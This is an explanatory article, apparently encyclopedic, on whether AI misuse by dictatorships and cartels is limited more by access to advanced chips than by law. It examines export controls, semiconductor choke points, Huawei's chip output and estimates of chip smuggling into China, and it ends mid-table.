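# Is AI misuse by authoritarian states and cartels limited by access to technology or by law?

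## What does the argument claim?

One common view is that dictatorships and criminal cartels, such as drug-trafficking organisations, are kept from misusing artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by the difficulty of getting the technology. Its supporters argue that law does little to stop these groups because they don't obey laws they dislike. Most supporters have in mind the advanced chips that large AI systems need and that only a few firms can make.

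People fear different kinds of misuse from governments and from smaller groups. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, worries about governments using swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance that reads everyone's messages, propaganda tailored to each citizen, and AI advice on how to take and keep power. The usual fears about smaller groups are biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, discusses both and warns that AI could let terrorists mount attacks that once only great powers could.

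### Chips, compute and models

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that applies them to a question. Developers train the model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting the numbers until its answers improve. They do this once for each model, usually on thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. It often takes only a few chips, though a company with millions of users needs many. Compute is the computing power used for training or inference, and people count it in arithmetic operations or in chips.

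Compute matters because, other things being equal, training a model with more of it makes the model more capable. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, January 2025) illustrates this with invented figures, in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation above 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. They also stress that chips are physical objects, which officials can count and inspect, whereas algorithms and data are much harder to track.

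A model's owner can either host it or release its weights. A hosted model stays on the owner's servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the owner can monitor users and cut them off. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) argues that only open weights make an AI truly the user's own property, but that they also remove any gatekeeper who might turn a criminal away. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. Nobody can recall a model after its public release.

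### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Law restrains only those who comply with it or whom someone can punish.
2. Dangerous uses of AI need a scarce input.
3. Few suppliers make that input.
4. Somebody can make those suppliers refuse a dangerous buyer.
5. The buyer has no adequate substitute.
6. So denial of supply limits misuse where law does not.

The claim that denying access limits misuse rests on premises 2 to 5. Premise 1 gives the reason to restrict supply rather than simply outlaw the misuse. A reader could reject premise 1, think that law works fairly well on cartels, and still believe that a shortage of chips holds some of them back.

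The premise about law also combines two separate ideas, since a person may follow a rule because they accept it or because they fear the consequences of breaking it. In a more careful version of the argument, Hendrycks and colleagues say that threats of retaliation work by influencing a rival's intent. They argue that threats are a poor way to manage terrorists, who are less predictable than states, so governments should limit what terrorists can do. In this version, it hardly matters whether a dangerous actor respects the law, because the aim is to deny it the means to do harm.

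In the next two premises, "input" could mean chips for training, chips for inference, the weights of a finished model, or an account on a hosted one. Different companies supply each of these, in different numbers, and a shortage of one doesn't imply a shortage of the others. A step in the supply chain is a choke point if it has so few suppliers that a buyer can't get the product when they refuse to sell. The production of advanced chips is the usual candidate.

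Premise 4 does not specify who decides that a company will refuse a customer. The company may decide for itself, but more often a government requires it to refuse through an export control. This is a law that forbids, or requires a license for, the sale of listed goods, software or services to listed countries or users. The argument therefore also relies on law, though on law that binds the seller rather than the dictator.

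What counts as "adequate" in the last premise depends on the use. An older chip may be a poor substitute for someone trying to build the world's most capable model but a good one for someone writing fraudulent emails. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each buyer and purpose, and it fails unless all four supply premises hold at once for the same input.

### Two uses of the argument

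Opponents of AI regulation mostly use premise 1 by itself. An early example is the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (June 2023), in which the policy analyst Adam Thierer called bans and pauses on AI development "largely futile because many nations will not agree to them". But he accepted in the same study that treaties, sanctions and other accords can help with some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons.

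McBride and Thierer (2025) made the argument more bluntly in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published on 29 January 2025. They wrote that "global AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal nations", and that states in general cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened. They noted that China had recently declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. They advised the United States to accept no binding limits on its own AI industry, arguing that other countries would take advantage of such limits to catch up or pull ahead.

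This adds to premise 1 the claim that rules slow down the people who keep them. That claim does not depend on chips being scarce, and McBride and Thierer doubt that the scarcity will last. They argue that governments could check compliance with nuclear treaties because the weapons often needed components that were rare, very expensive or too bulky to move easily. Training a leading AI model also takes vast resources today, but in their view "this is changing rapidly". If they are right, that is a reason to distrust treaties and, though they don't intend it, chip controls as well. Their argument is about international agreements, so it is narrower than the popular slogan that AI rules bind only the law-abiding. The slogan also covers domestic law, which police and courts can enforce against people who never agreed to it.

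Supporters of export controls share the low opinion of foreign promises and carry on to the conclusion. Amodei wrote in January 2025, days after a strong and cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had led many people to ask whether the controls were pointless. AI that outdoes almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars at least, he argued, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. Well-enforced export controls were "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". A year later Amodei called chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", and argued against selling either to the Chinese Communist Party. (Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that these controls would hold back.)

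The nonproliferation chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* bases its proposals on weapons control. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any later transfer, and inspectors would visit to check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. Chips are one of three inputs, in the sense of premise 2, that they want governments and companies to guard. Developers would also protect model weights from theft and insider leaks, and control access to hosted models by screening customers and blocking dangerous requests.

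The two uses combine in several ways, so a person's opinion of AI regulation is a poor guide to their opinion of chip exports. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, holds both. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), he told a US Senate committee in June that compute is "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race", and that strict export controls are consistent with light-touch regulation at home. He argued that the United States never took free enterprise to require selling rockets to the Soviet Union. Amodei wants export controls too, but with heavier regulation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes mandatory outside testing for models above a certain amount of compute and, modeled on the agency that certifies aircraft, a government power to block the release of those that fail. Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and criticize, a "hands-off" camp that wants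 neither controls nor regulation and would sell chips to whoever can pay.

### Why a state and a cartel test it differently

People mention dictators and cartels in one breath because both break rules that others keep. Beyond that they have little in common as buyers.

A large state that is refused a technology can try to build its own. Feith, who wants tighter controls, credits China with world-class engineers, enormous energy resources, sophisticated AI companies and a government willing to commit resources to strategic technologies. Such a state also writes its own law. Foreign governments can punish its suppliers and agents abroad, but no court at home will stop its security services from using AI as they please. It can house data centres on its territory and seize those that others have built there, a risk that Amodei raises about non-democratic countries where foreign companies are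 building large ones. But it needs a great deal of compute to match the leaders. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 5, and on whether homemade, smuggled or rented chips can replace those the state cannot buy.

A cartel has money but will not build a chip industry, so it must buy, rent or steal what others make. It can also be punished in ways a government cannot, because its members live in somebody's jurisdiction and some of them go to prison. Premise 1 is therefore less obviously true of cartels than of dictators. It is unclear how much technology a cartel needs. If its purposes require a huge training run, it faces the same few suppliers as a state and has fewer ways around them. If it needs only a hosted account, or an open-weight model on a handful of chips, the argument has to be about the companies that build and release models rather than the makers of advanced chips.

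"State" also covers a wide range. Amodei separates China, which develops leading models, from undemocratic countries whose large data centres could run such models but which cannot advance the technology. He notes that North Korea, among the most repressive states, has no significant AI industry. A small, poor dictatorship answers to no court, like China, but has to buy nearly everything, like a cartel.

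The best-known advocates of supply control differ on whom it should target. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the technology from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. To restrain a superpower, they rely mainly on deterrence, the threat to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They think it implausible that companies could protect model weights from a superpower's spies, and they hope China will guard its own chips, much as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. Amodei wants to deny the technology to China. Against lone attackers and small groups, he looks instead to safeguards inside the models, and to legislation, because nothing obliges companies to keep safeguards that cost them money. Drug cartels, which want profit rather than mass death, don't quite fit either description of whom to guard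 against.

### Denial, delay and relative lead

To "limit" misuse, as the conclusion puts it, can mean three different things.

- **Denial:** the buyer never gets the ability.
- **Delay:** the buyer gets it, but later than it otherwise would.
- **Relative lead:** the buyer may get it, but others stay ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny access to dangerous biological capabilities through an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. Such a model could help a small group engineer a pathogen. The ban would set a fixed danger threshold, a level of ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, even if a government has a far more capable model.

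Amodei's argument about China is mostly about holding a lead in AI. He suggests that a nation three years behind might face its rival as medieval swordsmen would face Second World War Marines. In his 2025 essay, he says the goal is to prevent military dominance, and that China and other authoritarian countries should still have the benefits of AI in science and medicine. He grants that a lead won through chip controls may be temporary, but it could become lasting because AI systems can eventually help build better ones. He gave another reason to prefer a lead to parity in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. If the two countries are evenly matched, he said, it will be rational for each to keep pushing, with almost nothing to stop them.

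Delaying access to technology can help when timing matters. Amodei judges that China is several years behind in producing leading chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for powerful AI very likely falls within those years, so a delay of that length would be very valuable even if China caught up afterwards. People disagree about whether the delay is worth its drawbacks.

Amodei's invented scale shows how a restriction can preserve a leader's advantage without permanently denying a rival a dangerous ability. Suppose the rival can afford a $10 million model that solves 40% of coding tasks, and the leader a $100 million model that solves 60%. Some time later, both spend ten times as much. The rival's model now solves 60% and the leader's, if the pattern holds, 80%. The gap is as wide as before, but if the ability that comes at 60% is dangerous in itself, the restriction has only delayed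 the rival in getting it.

The same evidence can therefore count for or against supply control, depending on which of these goals the control was meant to achieve. Smuggling is the clearest case. Amodei doubts that anyone designed the export controls to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argues that a billion dollars of trade can stay hidden, that ten or a hundred billion is much harder to conceal, and that a lead can survive leaks on the smaller scale. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect the locks they would build into chips to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not eliminate it. Controls on weights have no such margin, because one public copy of a model that could design a pathogen would put that model permanently within reach of every group the ban was supposed to exclude.

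## Where are the choke points in AI hardware?

An advanced AI chip goes through about half a dozen stages on its way to a data centre, and at several of them one to three companies do nearly all the work. Most of these companies are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. This supports the premise that, for advanced chips, few suppliers make the scarce input. It is harder to say whether a refused buyer can find a substitute. China is the main test, because it is the only refused buyer with a large chip industry of its own.

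### From design to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. According to *Stack battles* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Nvidia accounts for roughly half of the AI chips installed worldwide and as much as two-thirds of their computing capacity. Google, Amazon and AMD design rival chips. A newcomer's biggest problem is software. Nvidia released CUDA, the tools that programmers use to run AI on its chips, twelve years before China's Huawei introduced its own version, CANN. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often call CANN unstable and badly documented. Chip designers also need access to a factory. In 2022 the Chinese firm Biren announced the BR100, allegedly the fastest chip on the market at the time, but it never went on sale because export restrictions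 cut Biren off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. These are low-volume products: ASML (2026) reported selling 86 new lithography machines of all kinds in the second quarter. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and even those took a long time to perfect. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), ASML sold its first commercial machine of the "immersion" DUV type in 2003. Models good enough for 7-nanometre chips arrived only in time for TSMC to start producing them in 2018. (The nanometre figure is now just a label for a generation of technology, and smaller means newer.)

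TSMC dominates the next step, fabrication. Counterpoint Research puts its share of the contract chipmaking market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 6.4%. China's SMIC is third, with 5.4% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan. These shares cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is higher. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean, so neither offers China much of an alternative. Experience also matters a lot. At 7 nanometres, Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, below 50%, against 90% at TSMC.

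An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data very quickly. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking layers of ordinary memory, called DRAM, and placing the stack beside the processor. Stacking is difficult, and three companies share the market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, does not appear in the HBM figures, though its share of all DRAM rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

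Packaging joins the processor and memory with thousands of tiny wires. Virtually all American AI chips go through CoWoS, a TSMC process whose capacity target has risen to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. A failed package wastes all the expensive parts inside it, which discourages beginners, but China already has experience. Epoch AI, a research group, points out in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that foreign companies have sent chips to Chinese packaging firms for decades, and that export controls leave out much of the equipment for the newest techniques.

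Finally, companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Foxconn build the chips into servers. Assembling the largest systems is hard, and Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with a rack of 72 chips. But server makers buy the scarce parts from other companies, so restricting server sales adds little if those suppliers already refuse to sell. A few companies own most of the finished machines. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

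### How concentration becomes power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent.

- **Detectable:** a large AI cluster has tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes and fills a building the size of several football fields.
- **Excludable:** whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
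- **Quantifiable:** each type of chip has a known speed, so officials can work out how much computing power an owner has.
- **Concentrated in supply:** a few companies control the crucial steps, which strengthens the other three properties.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing, and that an owner could hide a data centre underground. They also accept that individual copies of a finished model, which need few chips, are very hard to find. Their case is therefore strongest for the large clusters that train leading models.

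The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how governments turn such positions into power. Companies looking for efficiency build networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. Newcomers join the hubs that everyone else already uses, so the hubs grow and become harder to leave. A government with authority over a hub can use it as a weapon in two ways, though nobody designed the networks for this. It can collect information about whoever uses the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

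A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare the messaging system that banks use for international payments with the internet. In the messaging system, the United States and its allies could watch and exclude others as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could watch without its allies' help, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off.

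AI hardware looks more like the payments case. Washington has direct authority over Nvidia, but ASML answers to the Dutch government, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States can claim some authority over foreign products that rely on American technology, but it still needs other governments to cooperate. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies continue to sell China chipmaking tools, parts and servicing, undercutting American firms that face tighter rules. Farrell and Newman's theory also fits chips only loosely, because they studied networks that become more useful as more people join, whereas ASML's position rests mainly on know-how that rivals haven't managed to reproduce. That kind of hub can lose its power if a single rival learns to make the product, even if nobody else switches supplier.

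### How much can Huawei make?

Huawei's output of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend, is the best measure of China's progress. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because the chips differ so much in power, Epoch converts both totals into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's speed with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100. Huawei's expected output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei would produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

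Epoch estimated the number of Huawei chips from the memory available for them: 750,000 with memory slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, 240,000 with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 with HBM smuggled in 2026. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because they rest on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, but the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expectations.

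The 4% figure therefore overstates what China could produce alone. The chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) amount to only about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. If Chinese firms also supply all of the slower memory, which Epoch considers possible, the share rises to roughly 2%.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a lower estimate in October 2025, comparing Huawei with all American-designed AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's. It worked out Nvidia's 2025 production from revenue and prices, assumed that the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, and scaled up the result using Nvidia's 63% share of TSMC's packaging capacity. This gave an American total of 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is a newer Nvidia chip worth nearly four H100s). Other analysts' forecasts for Huawei ranged from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1–2% of the American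 total. These percentages cover only one year's production. China's share of installed computing capacity is larger because it also imports chips, both legally and illegally. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately used high figures for Huawei's output: 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and two million in 2026. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000 chips in 2025, so the earlier forecasts were too low. But they were right that Huawei was far behind Nvidia, whose output keeps growing.

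All these estimates rely heavily on models of factory capacity. As of October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found a processor made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so it was unclear whether China had yet produced such chips in volume on its own. The estimates also compare rated speeds, which probably makes Huawei's chips look better than they are in practice. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's own engineers.

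Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, which often matters more than calculating speed for running a finished model. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM in 2028, the chips it made that year would have about 1% of the total calculating speed of Nvidia's but 3.2% of the memory bandwidth. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them, and plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year. Chinese developers are starting to get real use from the hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to around 4,000 recent Nvidia ones. Still, Huawei's own AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus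 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is the right figure for judging an American lead. But if misuse becomes dangerous at a fixed level of computing, the relevant figure is Huawei's total output, and 880,000 H100-equivalents a year is a lot of computing power.

### Memory and lithography

Memory is Huawei's main problem for now, as SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted in 2025. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect around the start of 2025, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is racing to replace that supply. According to SemiAnalysis forecasts that Epoch uses, CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

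Huawei has also designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). One version of the Ascend 950 apparently uses memory similar to the kind in phones. Huawei intends this version for processing the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed, and saves its HBM for chips that generate the answer.

More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone won't close the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200-fold. In 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to about 9-fold, so the total gap is still about 100-fold. By then China will have solved much of its memory problem, and its weaker processors will hold it back instead.

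Those processors are weak largely because China can't get EUV machines. SMIC has to make fine patterns through several exposures on DUV machines, which is slow and produces more faulty chips. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030, and expects Chinese-made advanced lithography machines only after that. Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking two layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

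China is also behind in the older technology. Chinese companies were reportedly testing a DUV immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2025, but the Institute for Progress cites an analyst who doubts they will win a meaningful share of that market within ten years. ASML could still sell most Chinese buyers some older machines that can make 7-nanometre chips.

Some observers rate China's progress much more highly. American Affairs (2026) argues that China is already ascendant in chipmaking equipment and that this will dramatically affect the global industry by the end of the decade. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM one generation behind the leaders, while Epoch puts it two behind. The disagreement over equipment may be smaller than it looks, because chipmakers also need machines to etch, coat and inspect wafers, and China could do very well in those while remaining years behind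 in lithography.

### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

Critics say that export controls backfire because keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China gave Huawei a protected market and convinced Chinese companies that foreign suppliers could abandon them at any time. The market has moved in Huawei's favour. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) now puts it at zero. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 86% of a $67 billion market by 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

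Besides bringing in money, these customers may help Huawei improve CANN, the software for its chips. Developers who have to use the chips find faults in the software, which Huawei can then fix. Epoch thinks this could eventually make CANN competitive, though the process has barely begun.

Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips anyway. The Chinese government named hardware as a weak point in a 2017 plan, five years before the United States restricted AI chip sales in October 2022. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. This is good evidence of Beijing's intentions, but Chinese companies kept using Western hardware. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on it. The controls may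 well have persuaded these companies to buy Chinese chips, which the 2017 plan had not done.

But the Chinese government is also responsible for some of Nvidia's lost market share. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of some Nvidia chips that American rules allowed. Washington then approved sales of the more powerful H200, yet by April 2026 none had reached China, which Feith attributes partly to resistance in Beijing.

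Market share is also the wrong measure of how many chips Huawei makes. Huawei can already sell everything it produces, and its factories can hardly keep up, so more customers can't raise its output much this year or next. The argument that export controls backfire is more convincing over a longer period, because Chinese chipmakers can use the extra revenue to build factories. CXMT's growth is weak evidence for this, because the whole DRAM market grew by 385% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research, and a memory maker would have prospered with or without export controls. The controls have probably strengthened Huawei's position at home while reducing the number of good chips that China can make for now.

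### China's leverage

China has choke points of its own. ASML has the firmest monopoly in the supply chain, but it depends on Chinese rare earths for critical components of its machines. These metals are used in magnets and other precision parts. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that newly tightened Chinese export curbs on them were likely to affect ASML. ASML also needs China as a customer. TrendForce reported that China had provided 42% of the company's sales in the third quarter of 2025.

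Beijing answered earlier chip controls by restricting raw materials for chipmaking, Sastry and colleagues note. The threat of retaliation can also be effective. In 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule extending its restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Feith told the Senate that the Trump administration shelved the rule after China threatened to retaliate, which left blacklisted firms able to keep buying through subsidiaries.

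Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths if suppliers refuse to sell it chips or EUV machines, though rare earths can't replace either. That threat weakens the premise that suppliers can be made to refuse. It is hard to say who would suffer more if both sides cut each other off. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, but that estimate doesn't show what a long rare-earth embargo would do.

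### How long might each choke point last?

EUV lithography is the strongest choke point. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and the choke point will probably hold into the early 2030s if the Dutch government keeps blocking their export to China. It could last longer, since ASML took fifteen years to get from its first DUV immersion machine to one fit for 7-nanometre chips. But followers who know that something can be done usually do it faster, and stacked circuits might make EUV less necessary. TSMC's lead over SMIC should last about as long as the choke point, since it depends heavily on EUV machines.

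High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint in 2026 and will probably ease first, from about 2028. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. Nvidia's software advantage could shrink over a similar period as Chinese developers get used to Huawei's chips. Packaging and server assembly hardly hold China back.

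A small dictatorship has to buy its chips, so the choke points will constrain it until a supplier outside the American-led group has chips to spare. Huawei has none yet because it can't fill its orders in China. If Chinese memory production grows as planned, that could change around 2030, and governments that the US refuses to supply could then try to buy from China.

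## Have export controls kept advanced chips out of China?

Export controls have only partly kept advanced chips out of China. Chinese companies have probably obtained hundreds of thousands of restricted American chips through smugglers, and they rent more in data centres abroad. They still have far less computing power than American companies. It is hard to say how much of that gap the controls explain, partly because Beijing has turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

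### The rules since 2022

Early American restrictions covered chipmaking machines and individual companies, such as Huawei in 2019. The Commerce Department turned to the chips themselves in 2022 and has changed course several times since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, gives the main dates up to the middle of 2025:

- **October 2022:** the department restricted exports to China of all advanced chips with certain characteristics.
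- **October 2023:** it tightened the rules and widened their scope. Nvidia went on selling to China by offering the H20, a chip designed to stay within the limits.
- **April 2025:** it required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped the sales.
- **July 2025:** the United States lifted the H20 restriction, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself.

In December 2025 the US government went further and moved to allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip. The Commerce Department had until then refused nearly every application to sell such chips, but in January it began to review applications case by case, with conditions that included independent testing in the United States and proof that sales would not cause shortages for American customers. A House committee later released the licensing records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips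 for China* (2026) reports that companies applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December and May, and officials approved more than 879,000.

Very few of these chips arrived. The records, dated 11 May, list the approved orders as not shipped. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under its own import licences. James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of what each company may buy under its American licence has to stay outside the mainland.

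Then the sales stopped again. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. In November it told investors that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The analyst Erich Grunewald estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales. (At $25,000 each, roughly what Epoch assumes for an H100, $2.4 billion would buy more than twice that many. Some of the chips may have gone to Chinese companies' data centres abroad, or the H200s may have cost a good deal more.)

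As of December 2026, a Chinese company can in principle buy an H200 legally but will struggle to get one delivered. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain under export control.

### Estimating what nobody records

Any estimate of chip smuggling into China has to start from the cases that came to light. Epoch collected allegations from 2024 and 2025, mostly from indictments and newspaper investigations, that chips were physically moved into China in breach of American controls. The alleged shipments total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case is that of a college student with six old chips. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the total.

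Epoch is almost certain that the real figure is higher than that total, which includes only the schemes that somebody noticed. The total could still be too high, since courts have not ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate trade and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the quantity smuggled twice, once from evidence of each step.

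In its diversion model, Epoch discounts each alleged case for the chance that it is false or exaggerated, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks gets detected. The Super Micro case, which rests on an indictment, counts for $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion in servers. The Megaspeed case rests on press reports, and Epoch allows that those chips may never have gone to China.

The detection rate is mostly guesswork. Epoch's central estimate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. It drew on research on tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, such as drugs, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

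This model gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty is about smuggling that nobody has seen, so better evidence on the known cases would not remove it. By rough arithmetic, if the total is 530,000 and investigators and reporters found a quarter of it, Epoch must be accepting about 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents as real. A detection rate of 80% would then imply a total of about 160,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 1.3 million. Epoch gives the top of its detection range as 60% in a footnote, which would raise the low figure to about 220,000.

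The resale model starts with the black market in China, where dealers can be fairly open because selling these chips is legal there. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another a single order of 2,000. Epoch multiplies a plausible number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025) by plausible annual sales per dealer (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips). It raises the upper limit on sales for the months of the H20 ban, when the *Financial Times* reported that a single seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers bring in without a dealer. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

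Epoch then averages the two models, giving more weight to diversion, and estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either model's own, partly because averaging tends to cancel out extreme values. The models also share some evidence, so their agreement supports the estimate less than it would if they were independent.

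By Epoch's figures, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by then. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the country's compute at the median estimate, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end.

### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

In an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended their estimate to cover 2025. Epoch compares the medians as follows.

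| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – | 103,000 | – |
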